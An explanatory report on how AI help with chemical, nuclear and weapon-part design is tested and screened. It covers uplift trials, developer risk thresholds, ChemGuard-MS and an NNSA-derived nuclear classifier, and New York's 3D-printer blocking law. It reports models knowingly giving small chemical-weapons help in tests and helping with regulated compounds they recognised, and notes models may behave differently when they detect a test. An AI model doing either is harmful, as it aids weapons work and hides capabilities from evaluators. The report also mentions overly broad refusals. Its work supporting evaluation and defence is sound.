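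Expert red-teaming is closer to real use. Specialists spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from a model, then rate what it gave them. They can ask follow-up questions and notice when a figure is wrong by a factor of ten. A novice would probably miss such an error, so expert sessions can overstate what a novice would achieve. The ratings also depend on which experts take part.

In an agent task, testers give the model a goal and some software, then check what it produces. For reactors, they might supply a simulator and ask for a harmless change to a published core design. This shows whether the model can complete a job with many steps, but the results can be hard to grade. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it will retire one of its automated biology tests, whose grader may pass designs that would not work in a laboratory and reject some that would.

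Some agent tasks test whether a model is willing to help rather than whether it can. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help towards chemical weapons in tests where they operated a computer, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). An audit of 22 models' responses to chemical requests also tests safeguards more than ability.

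Testers have to stop a model from refusing in order to measure its ability, because a model that refuses every question scores the same as one that knows nothing. Anthropic therefore runs many of its weapons tests on "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have the safeguards removed.

Only a controlled trial, which compares people with and without the AI, measures uplift directly.

### A trial with 100 people

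Suppose researchers want to test whether an AI agent helps untrained people make a harmless but difficult chemical. They recruit 100 people and randomly assign them to two groups of 50. One group can use textbooks, the internet and ordinary software, and the other can use all of that plus the agent. Five people succeed without the agent and nine succeed with it.

The success rate is 10% without the agent and 18% with it, so the uplift is 8 percentage points. It would also be accurate to say that the agent nearly doubled the success rate.

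With groups this small, though, a few lucky or unlucky participants could produce the whole difference. The usual way to allow for this is to calculate a standard error, which estimates how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the trial with different people:

√(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 50 + 0.18 × 0.82 ÷ 50) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 percentage points

An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 13.5 points, on each side of the result, from about minus 5.5 to plus 21.5 points. The agent might therefore have slightly lowered people's success rate or tripled it, so the trial does not show whether the agent helped. A developer could correctly report "no statistically significant uplift", but that would be very weak evidence that the model was safe.

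If the researchers got the same percentages with 500 people in each group, the interval would shrink to between 3.7 and 12.3 points, which would be good evidence that the agent helped. They would need about 290 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 8 points. At $2,000 a person for laboratory time and supervision, a trial of that size would cost nearly $1.2 million, and the developer might release a better model before the trial finished.

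A trial of the whole path to a weapon would be harder still. In the earlier example of a novice who needed a design, materials and a properly made product, AI raised the overall chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 200. Even with AI, a trial of 50 novices would have only about a one-in-five chance of producing at least one success, so researchers have to test one step at a time and then estimate how the steps combine.

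### Why chemistry has so few trials

Bengio and colleagues found that evaluators had paid less attention to chemical risks than to biological ones. Chemical risks are difficult to evaluate, partly because researchers who study how well AI helps people develop a chemical weapon could unintentionally break national security laws or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Publishing the results could also help someone develop such a weapon.

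Researchers often use a harmless substitute for making a weapon, such as making a medicine. The substitute can test whether an AI system helps a novice follow a procedure and recover from mistakes. But it leaves out the difficulty of getting controlled ingredients and surviving contact with a very toxic product, so success with the medicine probably overstates how well the same person would do with a weapon.

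Results are mixed even in biology, where more work has been done. One recent study found that models without safeguards gave substantial help, compared with the internet alone, on tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect. Bengio and colleagues caution that those studies were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and soon went out of date as models improved. The worked trial shows how a small study could miss a real effect.

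Testing also gets harder as models improve, because they get better at telling tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its developer could miss a dangerous ability.

### Anthropic: three chemists and two thresholds

Anthropic's account of chemical risk is the most detailed recent one in the large developers' documents discussed here. Anthropic's two thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons together.

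A model reaches the first, CB-1, if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon capable of catastrophic damage and use it. The second, CB-2, concerns new weapons. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

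In September 2026 Anthropic judged, without full certainty, that Mythos 5.1 should count as CB-1. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, citing weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement and mistakes that took expertise to catch.

The chemical evidence came from three chemistry experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, but the third gave it a 0, which means it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The average is 2, which none of them chose. Three ratings are too few to show whether the third expert was unlucky, asked harder questions or had higher standards.

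These scores, which Anthropic calls "uplift", are experts' opinions of how useful the model was. There was no comparison group, so they don't measure uplift as a controlled trial would. All the automated tests in this part of the card were biological.

This is still more than Anthropic had before. *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Future of Life Institute, November 2025), which compared eight developers, reported that Anthropic was prioritising biology and had no internal or external evaluations for chemical risk.

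The experts' comments may be more informative than their scores. The experts found calculations that were wrong by a factor of ten or more, and yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. People who knew how to challenge the model usually caught such errors, while others used the wrong figures in later steps. This supports the view that AI helps people with some training more than it helps complete beginners.

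In June 2026 Anthropic said that the judgement about CB-2 was "much less clear" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, so judgements from different dates may not be directly comparable.

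Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and again decided that it had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which teams spent 16 hours using the model to work on two scientific problems. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the other. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

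These savings are large, but they are only estimates. A second set of teams working without the model could have shown how many would finish anyway. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision but wants to know what result would have changed it. That is a fair request, because a developer that doesn't set the threshold in advance can always decide that a slightly better model is still below it.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends new third-party CB-2 tests and evaluations with more human participants. Larger groups would help most in chemistry, where a single expert's score could change the overall result.

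### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Chinese developers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which dates from December 2023, has two main risk levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". In 2025 OpenAI put its ChatGPT agent in the High category for biology and chemistry as a precaution, though it acknowledged in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the High threshold.

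GPT-6 Astra, the model that redesigned the stent, came out in September 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that it was the company's first model to receive a Critical rating, but the rating was for cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, last updated in April 2026, puts all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks under a single heading. The new version, v3.1, adds an earlier "tracked" level, at which a model gets a proportionate assessment and protections before it reaches a "critical" level. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, was the company's first to trigger an early warning for chemical and biological risk, which led to extra protections.

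All three companies put chemistry in the same category as biology. This makes some sense because the protections overlap, but it also means that a rating can be based almost entirely on biological tests. Readers can't tell whether a model rated High for "biological and chemical" risk would be rated High for chemistry alone. Hersman and Nelson's proposal for separate tests of each type of weapon would solve this.

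The Future of Life Institute's comparison included the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. It is already dated, because the DeepSeek model it covered, R1, is older than the V4.1 Flash model that researchers used in the wing-design test. Even a thorough evaluation of R1 would be little guide to what the newer model can do. Outsiders could supply some of the missing evidence by testing open-weight models themselves.

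### Reactors, drones and machine parts

Nuclear and radiological risks get less space than chemical ones. Google DeepMind names them in its framework, and its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) lists CBRN as one of four risk areas. Anthropic's September card has no section on them. OpenAI says its framework was built to track biological, chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities.

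The lack of a published test of AI models' nuclear knowledge is weak evidence that nobody has done one, because such tests may be secret. The people best qualified to write the questions work for governments, and a list of questions that a model answered well could reveal which information matters. Bengio and colleagues note that developers withhold some chemical and biological results for similar reasons.

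None of the three companies' main risk categories has a threshold specifically for conventional weapons, drones or machine parts. The nearest is Anthropic's threshold for AI that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-level research teams. Anthropic's examples of relevant fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

But Anthropic gave two reasons why Mythos 5.1 had not reached this threshold, and both were about AI research. The model had not doubled the pace of Anthropic's AI progress, and it was not close to replacing the company's researchers. A model could save an aircraft designer months of work without doing either.

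Developers measure design skills, but mostly to show customers how useful a model is. The September card reports results in organic chemistry and CAD among the model's general capabilities. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic says the new models designed three working electronic devices from scratch during testing. A safety evaluation could start from the same tasks. Testers could ask novices to design a substitute for an ordinary part they were not allowed to buy, such as a harmless pump, and see how many more succeeded with AI than without it. That would address the field where design help may matter most.

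### Who tests specialist tools

Large developers have teams of testers, but most specialist tools come from much smaller groups. The best figures are for biology, where Bengio and colleagues report that only 3% of 375 AI tools had any safeguards.

That figure comes from a 2025 announcement by the research group Epoch AI. Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* words it slightly differently, reporting safeguards in "fewer than 3%" of more than 360 models. Data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls all counted as safeguards, so a tool qualified even if its developer had tested it for danger and then released it without restrictions. The study also gave priority to recent models that were especially large, capable or influential. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards, so the true share among all biological tools could have been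 even lower.

Epoch AI's later and larger count, *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released after September 2024 and found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them. The share drops to 1.4% without the leading general-purpose models, nearly all of which have safeguards.

Only 2.3% of the models, or about 28, had a reported evaluation of dangerous capabilities. Of those, 68% were general-purpose models, which leaves roughly nine among more than 1,100 specialist models and research agents.

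Universities made most of the models in the database. A small research group is unlikely to have a red team, and may see no reason to want one if its model predicts which drugs will dissolve. Many of the untested tools are probably harmless, but a separate study cited by Bengio and colleagues rated 23% of the highest-performing biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

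The same database also provides the closest thing to a count of safeguards on chemistry tools. One of its two largest categories is small-molecule design, which includes software that proposes drug molecules and plans how to make them. Epoch AI does not give a separate safeguard rate for this category, so the overall rate of 1.4% is only a rough guide. The database does not cover tools for new materials, reactor cores or machine parts, so the rate would be a poor guide to those.

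Epoch AI used language models to extract most of the data from published papers and manually checked every entry that reported a safeguard. It could have missed tests that developers never wrote up, and it saw little of what drug companies build for their own use. It also didn't assess whether the safeguards worked.

Testing a tool and an agent separately also misses any extra risk from combining them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of large AI developers, warns of such risks in biology. Suppose a university releases a molecule generator in March, and in June a company releases an agent that can install and run it. If the university tested its generator, it did so before the agent existed, and the company may never have heard of the generator. Neither the university nor the company has an obvious reason to pay for testing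 the two together.

### What the law requires

In the United States, a 2023 executive order required developers to report safety tests of their largest models. The threshold for most models was 10²⁶ computing operations during training, but it was 1,000 times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The lower threshold would not have applied to a molecule generator trained on chemical structures. The government has since rescinded the order (Peppin, 2025).

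In October 2024 the US government's AI Safety Institute asked the public how developers should test and manage models that analyse or generate chemical or biological structures. The government's voluntary draft guidance from January 2025 included advice on chemical and biological misuse.

Two later sets of rules deal directly with severe risks from AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to assess CBRN risks, among others. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a CBRN weapon. Anthropic uses one compliance framework for both.

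In a template by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, the developer compares its test results with risk tiers, checks whether its protections are strong enough for the measured risk, and then decides whether to continue developing, releasing or using the model.

Neither set of rules covers the typical specialist tool. The EU code's safety chapter applies to general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 applies to models built for general use and trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A program that only designs reactor cores meets neither definition because it isn't general-purpose.

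A specialist tool would probably also be too small to fall under the EU or California rules. Among the biological models whose training computation Epoch AI could estimate, the largest used about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of California's. The rules could still cover some specialist tools indirectly, if the developer of a large general-purpose model tested it with chemical or engineering software attached. But neither set of rules would require the maker of that software to test it or to help with the developer's test.

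Lowering the computing thresholds would be a clumsy way to close this gap. Epoch AI thinks biological models depend more on good data than on computing power, and in the rocket-design study a small model trained for the task did better than much larger ones. A threshold low enough to include a dangerous molecule generator would also include many harmless programs. A rule based on function could be narrower. For example, it could require tests only for software that predicts a new molecule's toxicity to people, however little computing went into training it. That would still cover most of the drug industry, so the required test would have to be cheap enough for a university group to run.

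## Whether software can recognise a dangerous chemical or nuclear request

If tests show that a model could help someone make a weapon, its developer can withhold the model or try to block dangerous requests. Blocking them requires software, because a popular service receives far more requests than people could read.

If a user asks an AI system to plan how to make a molecule, a screening program could look the molecule up on a control list, but this works only if a government has already listed it. The program could also compare the molecule's structure or predicted effects with those of known dangerous chemicals. That might catch a molecule that no list covers, but it would also flag some harmless ones. Or the program could check whether the user wants to make something rather than just read about it. This works for any molecule, but it can't distinguish a request for a chemical weapon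 from a request for a new paint.

### Matching structures instead of names

When a chemical is on an official list, a supplier has a clear reason to refuse the order or ask for a licence. But a text search for the chemical's name misses many matches, because one chemical can have several names. For example, the painkiller called paracetamol in Britain is called acetaminophen in the United States, and it also has a long systematic name that describes its structure.

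Customs officers often run into the problem that one chemical can have many names. *The Nonproliferation Cheminformatics Compliance Tool (NCCT) Proof-of-Concept* (2023), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, lists a sample of 11 names for one controlled chemical. Variants of a chemical, such as different salts, also each have their own name and registry number. Officers typically have only seconds to decide whether a substance is a concern, according to the Stimson Center's *The Nonproliferation Compliance Cheminformatics Tool (NCCT) Moves to Field Testing*.

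Chemical families are harder still, because some list entries describe a shared core with places where different groups of atoms can attach. If a core has three such places and the entry allows ten groups at each, the entry covers 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 molecules, most of which chemists may never have made. A list would need all 1,000 names, but a program that reads structures needs only one rule to check whether a molecule has the core and whether the entry covers each attached group. This kind of check suits molecules better than printed parts, because chemists have standard ways to write down a structure.

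*Leveraging Cheminformatics to Bolster the Control of Chemical Warfare Agents* (Costanzi, Koblentz and Cupitt, 2020) proposed a program that would convert names and registry numbers into chemical structures before looking for a match. Companies already sold similar software for controlled drugs. Costanzi's research group at American University and the Stimson Center then built a prototype with funding from the Canadian government.

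The prototype's database held the structures of individual chemicals and chemical families from eight lists, including the Chemical Weapons Convention's Schedules, the Australia Group's list of precursors, and sanctions lists for Syria and Russia. A user entered a chemical's name or registry number, or drew the molecule. The program converted the entry into a standard structure and compared it with the database.

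A Canadian response team tried the prototype on a laptop during a simulated chemical incident in 2022. The developers later described trials on real customs declarations with identifying details removed. The prototype could find matches quickly, but it wasn't ready for frontline officers. It couldn't pick out the chemical from the other text on a form or check many shipments at once. Testers also had to look up some chemicals in outside databases before the program could recognise them.

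In 2024 the project team held two workshops, whose participants included customs and trade control officials from 13 countries. The Stimson Center's *Software Tools for Strategic Chemical Trade Control Enforcement* (2024) reports that participants wanted affordable tools that would work without an internet connection. They also saw a need to screen shipments when the shipper submits the documents, which would give officers more time than a check at the border.

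Costanzi has since released a free web tool called Chemical Match Finder for Chemical Weapons Control Lists, or CMF-CW. It covers several major lists, including the Schedules and the Australia Group's precursors. American University describes it as original software, whereas the prototype relied on a commercial desktop program. Users no longer have to buy or install a program, but a border post with no internet connection can't use the tool. The university's announcement includes no error rates, so readers can't easily judge how well the tool handles the untidy entries that the prototype couldn't process.

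The OPCW already had its own database for officers, but it lists known members of each family individually. A structural rule also covers members that nobody has made yet, which is an advantage when design software can generate designs for thousands of new molecules in a few hours.

Better software could also change what governments put on the lists. In 2023 the Australia Group's precursor list named 89 chemicals individually. The Stimson Center argued that year, in a commentary listed on its *Cheminformatics* project page, that structure matching would let governments list families of chemicals instead and close some of the gaps.

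Even after a perfect match, someone still has to decide whether to trust the buyer.

### Estimating danger from structure or effect

A molecule outside every listed family may still resemble a dangerous one. A program can measure the similarity by breaking both molecules into small fragments and dividing the number of kinds they share by the total number of kinds found in either. If one has 40 kinds of fragment, the other has 50 and they share 30, there are 60 kinds in total and the similarity is 30 ÷ 60, or 0.5. The screen flags any molecule whose similarity to a known dangerous one is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more dangerous molecules but also flags more harmless ones.

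Structural similarity is an imperfect guide to danger because a small change in structure can greatly alter what a molecule does in the body. Software can instead predict the effect, using a model trained on laboratory measurements of how other molecules act on particular proteins. In principle, this could catch a molecule with a known harmful effect but an unfamiliar structure, the case that worries Jogalekar.

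In *ChemGuard-MS*, a team led from Tongji University in Shanghai (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on 132 past cases in which US authorities had placed a compound under legal control. For each case, the screen could use only regulatory records that existed before the date of control. The team set the threshold so that the screen would flag about 5% of ordinary compounds.

In 25 of the cases, there were too few earlier records to use the screen. In the other 107, a screen based on similarity and basic physical and chemical properties caught 90 compounds (84%). It caught 57 of the 58 compounds that shared a core structure with an earlier controlled compound, and 33 of the 49 (67%) that had a new core.

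Predicted effects should help most with those compounds, but when the researchers added predictions for 12 human proteins, the screen caught 89 of the 107, one fewer than before. It caught one compound that the simpler screen had missed, but missed two that the simpler screen had caught.

The loss came from keeping the false alarm rate at 5%. Predictions also raise the scores of some harmless compounds, so the threshold for flagging a compound has to rise to keep that rate constant. A dangerous compound whose score rises less than the threshold can then fall below it. For some of the proteins, the researchers also had very few inactive compounds to check the predictions against.

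This result raises doubts about Jogalekar's proposal to list chemicals by what they do, but the evidence is indirect because the test cases were mainly newly controlled drugs. Predictions might work better or worse for chemical weapons.

### How 22 models responded to chemical requests

A model that can recognise restricted compounds could refuse to help with them, which might make a separate screen unnecessary. Shao and colleagues tested this by asking 22 open-weight and proprietary models about 100 compounds marked as risky in official or scientific records. They also asked about 200 reference compounds that had shown no activity in a set of toxicity tests.

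The models gave substantial operational help, meaning help to make, prepare or obtain the compound, in 74.8% of responses about the risk group, compared with 90.5% for the reference compounds. They explicitly refused in 22.1% of responses about the risk group and 6.1% of those about the reference compounds.

Lack of knowledge doesn't seem to be the main reason the models helped. When the researchers separately asked the models to identify the risk compounds, 64.9% of the answers mentioned that the compound was regulated. Models that mentioned this went on to help with the same compound 73.2% of the time, compared with 77.8% for those that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

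The 74.8% figure does not measure how often models help with chemical weapons, because medicines and psychoactive drugs make up 88.5% of the 3,344 compounds in the team's collection. Industrial poisons and weapons precursors are much rarer, and a pharmacist would consider some of the questions routine. The researchers also counted partial help, and they judged whether an answer was substantial without testing it in a laboratory.

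In a smaller test, the researchers asked eight models directly whether four listed compounds were precursors. The models identified the compound as a precursor in 44 of 64 answers, but only seven answers cited a legal framework that fitted the compound. This supports using a dedicated list tool for the legal question, since a chatbot may identify a chemical as hazardous without identifying the rules that apply.

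### Combining the compound with the request

ChemGuard-MS works outside the AI model and decides whether the model's tools may act on a request. A small language model sorts each request into one of four types. Descriptive requests ask what a compound is, and protective requests ask how to stay safe from it. The other two types, both called operational, cover how to make or change the compound and how to get it. Other software checks the compound against official records, compares its structure with those of controlled compounds and predicts its effects.

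The system then applies these rules:

- It allows descriptive and protective requests, even about a flagged compound.
- It stops an operational request if the compound has a flag.
- It holds an operational request for review if the evidence about the compound is incomplete.
- It allows an operational request if the evidence is complete and shows no cause for concern.

A nurse can therefore ask how to treat someone exposed to a poison, and a safety officer can ask how to store it. A screen that checked only the compound would block both requests.

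The team tested the system on 410 reference compounds and 82 compounds that US authorities began controlling after 2016. They paired each compound with 64 standard requests.

| Type of request | Requests tested | Stopped | Held for review | Allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational, risk compounds | 2,624 | 93.9% | 6.1% | None |
| Operational, reference compounds | 13,120 | 4.1% | 21.0% | 74.9% |
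| Descriptive or protective, all compounds | 15,744 | 0.3% | 1.4% | 98.3% |

The system allowed every protective request. All its mistakes with descriptive requests came from two of the standard wordings, one about filling in an approval form and one about editing a text. Both contained words that also appear in operational requests, and these triggered the classifier. More training examples of office work could probably fix this.

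The result for risk compounds is good, but it depended heavily on official records. These records contributed to the flags on 59 of the 77 compounds for which the system stopped operational requests. The structural comparison and predicted effects flagged the other 18 without them. In a separate historical test that used only earlier records, the system stopped 83.2% of operational requests about the 107 compounds it could score and held the rest. But it couldn't confirm the legal position for harmless compounds, so it also held every operational request about them that it didn't stop. A laboratory using the system in that form would have to review nearly all its work.

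The number of requests also overstates the size of the test. Every operational request about a given risk compound had the same outcome, so the 2,624 requests are closer to 82 independent tests. The system allowed operational requests for none of the compounds. As a rule of thumb, if something never happens in *n* tests, its true rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*, so the true share the system would let through could be as high as 3 ÷ 82, or 3.7%.

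The researchers had also seen the wording of the test requests while developing the system, although no request exactly matched its training text. Real users will word their requests in ways nobody planned for. The researchers simulated the laboratory tools and list testing with live ones among their next steps.

### Ten dangerous requests in 10,000

Suppose a service for chemists receives 10,000 operational requests in a month, ten of them dangerous. At the rates in the ChemGuard-MS test, the system would stop or hold all ten. It would also stop or hold 25.1% of the 9,990 harmless requests, which is about 2,500, or 250 for each dangerous one.

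The system would stop about 410 of the harmless requests outright and send the other 2,100 to a reviewer. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 175 hours, or about a month's work for one person. The system would already have stopped about nine of the ten dangerous requests, so the reviewer would find less than one on average among the 2,100 and would struggle to stay alert.

The figure of ten dangerous requests in 10,000 is an assumption, and the true share is probably much lower on most services. If only one request in 10,000 were dangerous, the system would still interrupt about 2,500 harmless ones. But the 25.1% rate applies only to operational requests, so the system would interrupt far fewer users on a service where people mostly ask for explanations.

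Most of these false alarms come from gaps in the records. Of the 410 reference compounds, the system held 86 because their identity or source needed checking, and flagged 17 as suspicious. Filling the gaps would take patient database work but no advance in AI. If better records cleared all 86, the number of harmless requests stopped or held would fall from about 2,500 to about 410.

A second check could reduce the number further. Anthropic uses this approach in its general safety filters, where a classifier that needs little computing power checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one that needs more. The first classifier can be overcautious because its flags don't lead directly to a refusal. In the chemists' example, a second check that cleared 95% of the harmless requests would leave about 125 of the original 2,500. But if it also wrongly cleared 5% of the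 dangerous ones, one dangerous request would get through every two months on average.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on what happens to the flagged request. A chatbot user expects an answer within seconds, while a company ordering a custom chemical may not mind waiting another day. A developer can also give a weaker response instead of refusing. Anthropic's Fable 5 sends some biology questions to an older model, though Mowshowitz complains in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the range of questions affected is "sometimes comically" broad.

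Developers can check for dangerous requests afterwards as well as in real time. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic lists offline monitoring and access controls alongside its real-time classifiers. Offline monitoring can use a whole series of conversations as evidence and doesn't delay honest users, but it is less useful if the user already has the answer they wanted.

### A classifier for nuclear conversations

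A conversation about nuclear topics may contain nothing that software can check against a list. Students, power engineers and weapons designers all discuss how neutrons behave, so screening depends on working out what the user is trying to learn. AI companies cannot easily judge this alone, because much of the knowledge about what would help a weapons programme is secret.

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish weapons development from discussions of nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a level of secrecy that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and Anthropic used it to build a classifier that sorts conversations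 into concerning and harmless. This was an early example of the kind of partnership that Hersman and Nelson later proposed.

The NNSA couldn't reveal its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to hand over customers' conversations, so they tested the classifier on artificial prompts. Anthropic generated more than 300 of them, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*, and the NNSA checked whether the classifier had labelled them correctly. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process.

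The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right, which news coverage, including Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), reported as 96%. Overall accuracy is the least useful of the three figures because it depends on the share of prompts that are dangerous. If one in 1,000 real conversations were dangerous, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

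The test produced no false alarms, which is more encouraging, but it probably contained few harmless prompts. All the errors were missed weapons prompts. These misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of weapons prompts, so weapons prompts must have been about 73% of the total (3.8 ÷ 5.2). That leaves roughly 85 harmless prompts out of a little over 300. By the rule of thumb used for ChemGuard-MS, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 85, or about 3.5%, which would mean 350 false alarms in 10,000 harmless nuclear conversations.

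Anthropic was already using the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic when it announced the results in August 2025. The company said the classifier worked well, but gave examples instead of error rates. Real conversations were less clear-cut than the artificial ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second step, which summarises and reviews flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless.

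The classifier also caught some Anthropic testers who were sending deliberately concerning prompts and didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the artificial test because the testers didn't write their prompts with the classifier in mind. But they were trying to look dangerous, and someone hiding real harmful intent would probably be less obvious.

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could copy it. The forum now has a group working on nuclear and radiological risks, which is developing shared evaluations and protections, according to the forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. The group publishes material only after experts have reviewed it, and its public description doesn't show whether any other company has adopted the classifier. Anthropic later included the classifier in a list of its past projects with the Department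 of Energy.

There is little public evidence of what the classifier has caught since then. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) presents notable cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas of harm, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but none of the seven is nuclear or chemical. Perhaps nobody made a serious attempt, or perhaps the classifier missed those who did. Anthropic and the NNSA would also have good reasons to keep a nuclear case secret.

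## Whether a 3D printer can recognise a gun part

Screening software can also run on the machine that makes an object. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that could eventually ban the sale of any 3D printer that doesn't check each job for guns before printing it. The two laws are the most developed legal attempt outside biology to screen physical designs. They apply to any design file, whether a person drew it, downloaded it or generated it with AI.

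### Counting home-made guns

Both states want fewer ghost guns, which are home-made guns without serial numbers. Police struggle to trace them, and someone who would fail a background check can still make one. In 2017 police reported about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to federal authorities. The figure for 2023 was nearly 27,500, according to US Justice Department figures cited in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026).

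The count does not separate printed guns from other home-made ones, such as those assembled from kits, so a change in the total may not reflect a change in printing. In California, for example, police recovered three ghost guns in 2013 and nearly 11,000 in 2021, but recoveries then fell by 23% over two years, according to the California Senate Committee on Public Safety's *AB 2047* (2026). The state tightened its rules on the unfinished parts that go into kits in 2022, which may explain some of the fall.

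Printed guns seem to have become more common at around the same time. Everytown, the gun-control group that sponsored California's law, reports that police recoveries of them rose 1,000%, or 11-fold, between 2020 and 2024. The committee's analysis doesn't give the underlying counts, and the rise would be much less alarming if the 2020 count was small.

Individual cases can be hard to interpret too. Police in San Jose found 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns and two printers in an 18-year-old's bedroom, which is clear evidence of printing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member who wrote the bill, also cited a raid in Santa Rosa in which police seized three printers and 167 guns. But 150 of those guns had serial numbers that someone had obliterated, so many of them probably came from a factory.

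An industry association told Lieb that the number of 3D printers worldwide had grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, and some now cost a few hundred dollars. By Everytown's count, eleven US states already ban most 3D-printed guns, and six more require serial numbers on them. The new laws extend regulation from the people who make guns to the printers.

### How software compares shapes

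3D printing normally starts with a digital model of the object. A program called a slicer divides the model into thin horizontal layers and converts them into instructions, which the printer's built-in software, or firmware, follows. Screening software could check the model for gun parts before slicing, or check the instructions afterwards.

Either way, the software would compare the design with a library of known gun parts. If the design were similar enough to one of those parts, the printer would refuse the job, as Syracuse Law Review's *“Blueprint Blocking” is New York’s New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* explains.

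Suppose the library contained only one object, a shelf bracket. The software could measure the bracket's dimensions, volume and holes, then score each new design from 0 to 1 for similarity to it. An exact copy would score 1, even if the user had turned it on its side. Another maker's bracket might score 0.85 and a coat hook 0.6. If the software blocked every design that scored at least 0.9, it would stop only close copies. A threshold of 0.8 would also block the other maker's bracket, and a threshold of 0.5 would block the coat hook as well.

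Julian Chultarsky of Physna, an Ohio company that develops this kind of software, told Lieb that geometric search was mature and ready for use on gun parts. Solomon Diamond, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College, compared the idea to a phone app that identifies a tree from a photo. Gun parts can be harder to identify than trees, because a printed tube could be meant for a gun, a garden sprinkler or a model rocket, and its shape may not show which.

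A complete, harmless object can also be mistaken for a weapon because it looks something like one. Stevenson (2026), in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, gives the example of a model of a hand drill.

The library also limits the screen because it can contain only designs that someone has already collected. An original gun design, whether from a person or an AI system, might not match anything in it. Chemical control lists can miss new molecules for the same reason.

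### New York's law

New York's rules are part of the state budget, which became law on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) covers both machines that build an object from a digital file and machines that cut one out of a larger piece, which would include computer-controlled milling machines. The software must block complete guns, unfinished frames, other major components and devices that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

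The printer must not start any job until the software has checked the file and decided it would not produce a gun part. If the software can't read the file, or relies on an online service that is down, the user will apparently have to wait.

Three state bodies had 90 days to convene a working group with experts in printing, AI, digital security, gun regulation and product safety. The group has a year to recommend minimum standards. The state's Division of Criminal Justice Services then has nine months to issue rules, and the sales ban begins a year after that. If everyone uses all the time allowed, the ban will start in about May 2029. But if the working group decides that blocking software is not technologically feasible, the state doesn't have to issue rules until the group decides that it is.

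The division may also build a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share the files with printer manufacturers and software developers, which would help them improve their software. Because the library would be a large collection of working gun designs, the law requires safeguards against theft and misuse.

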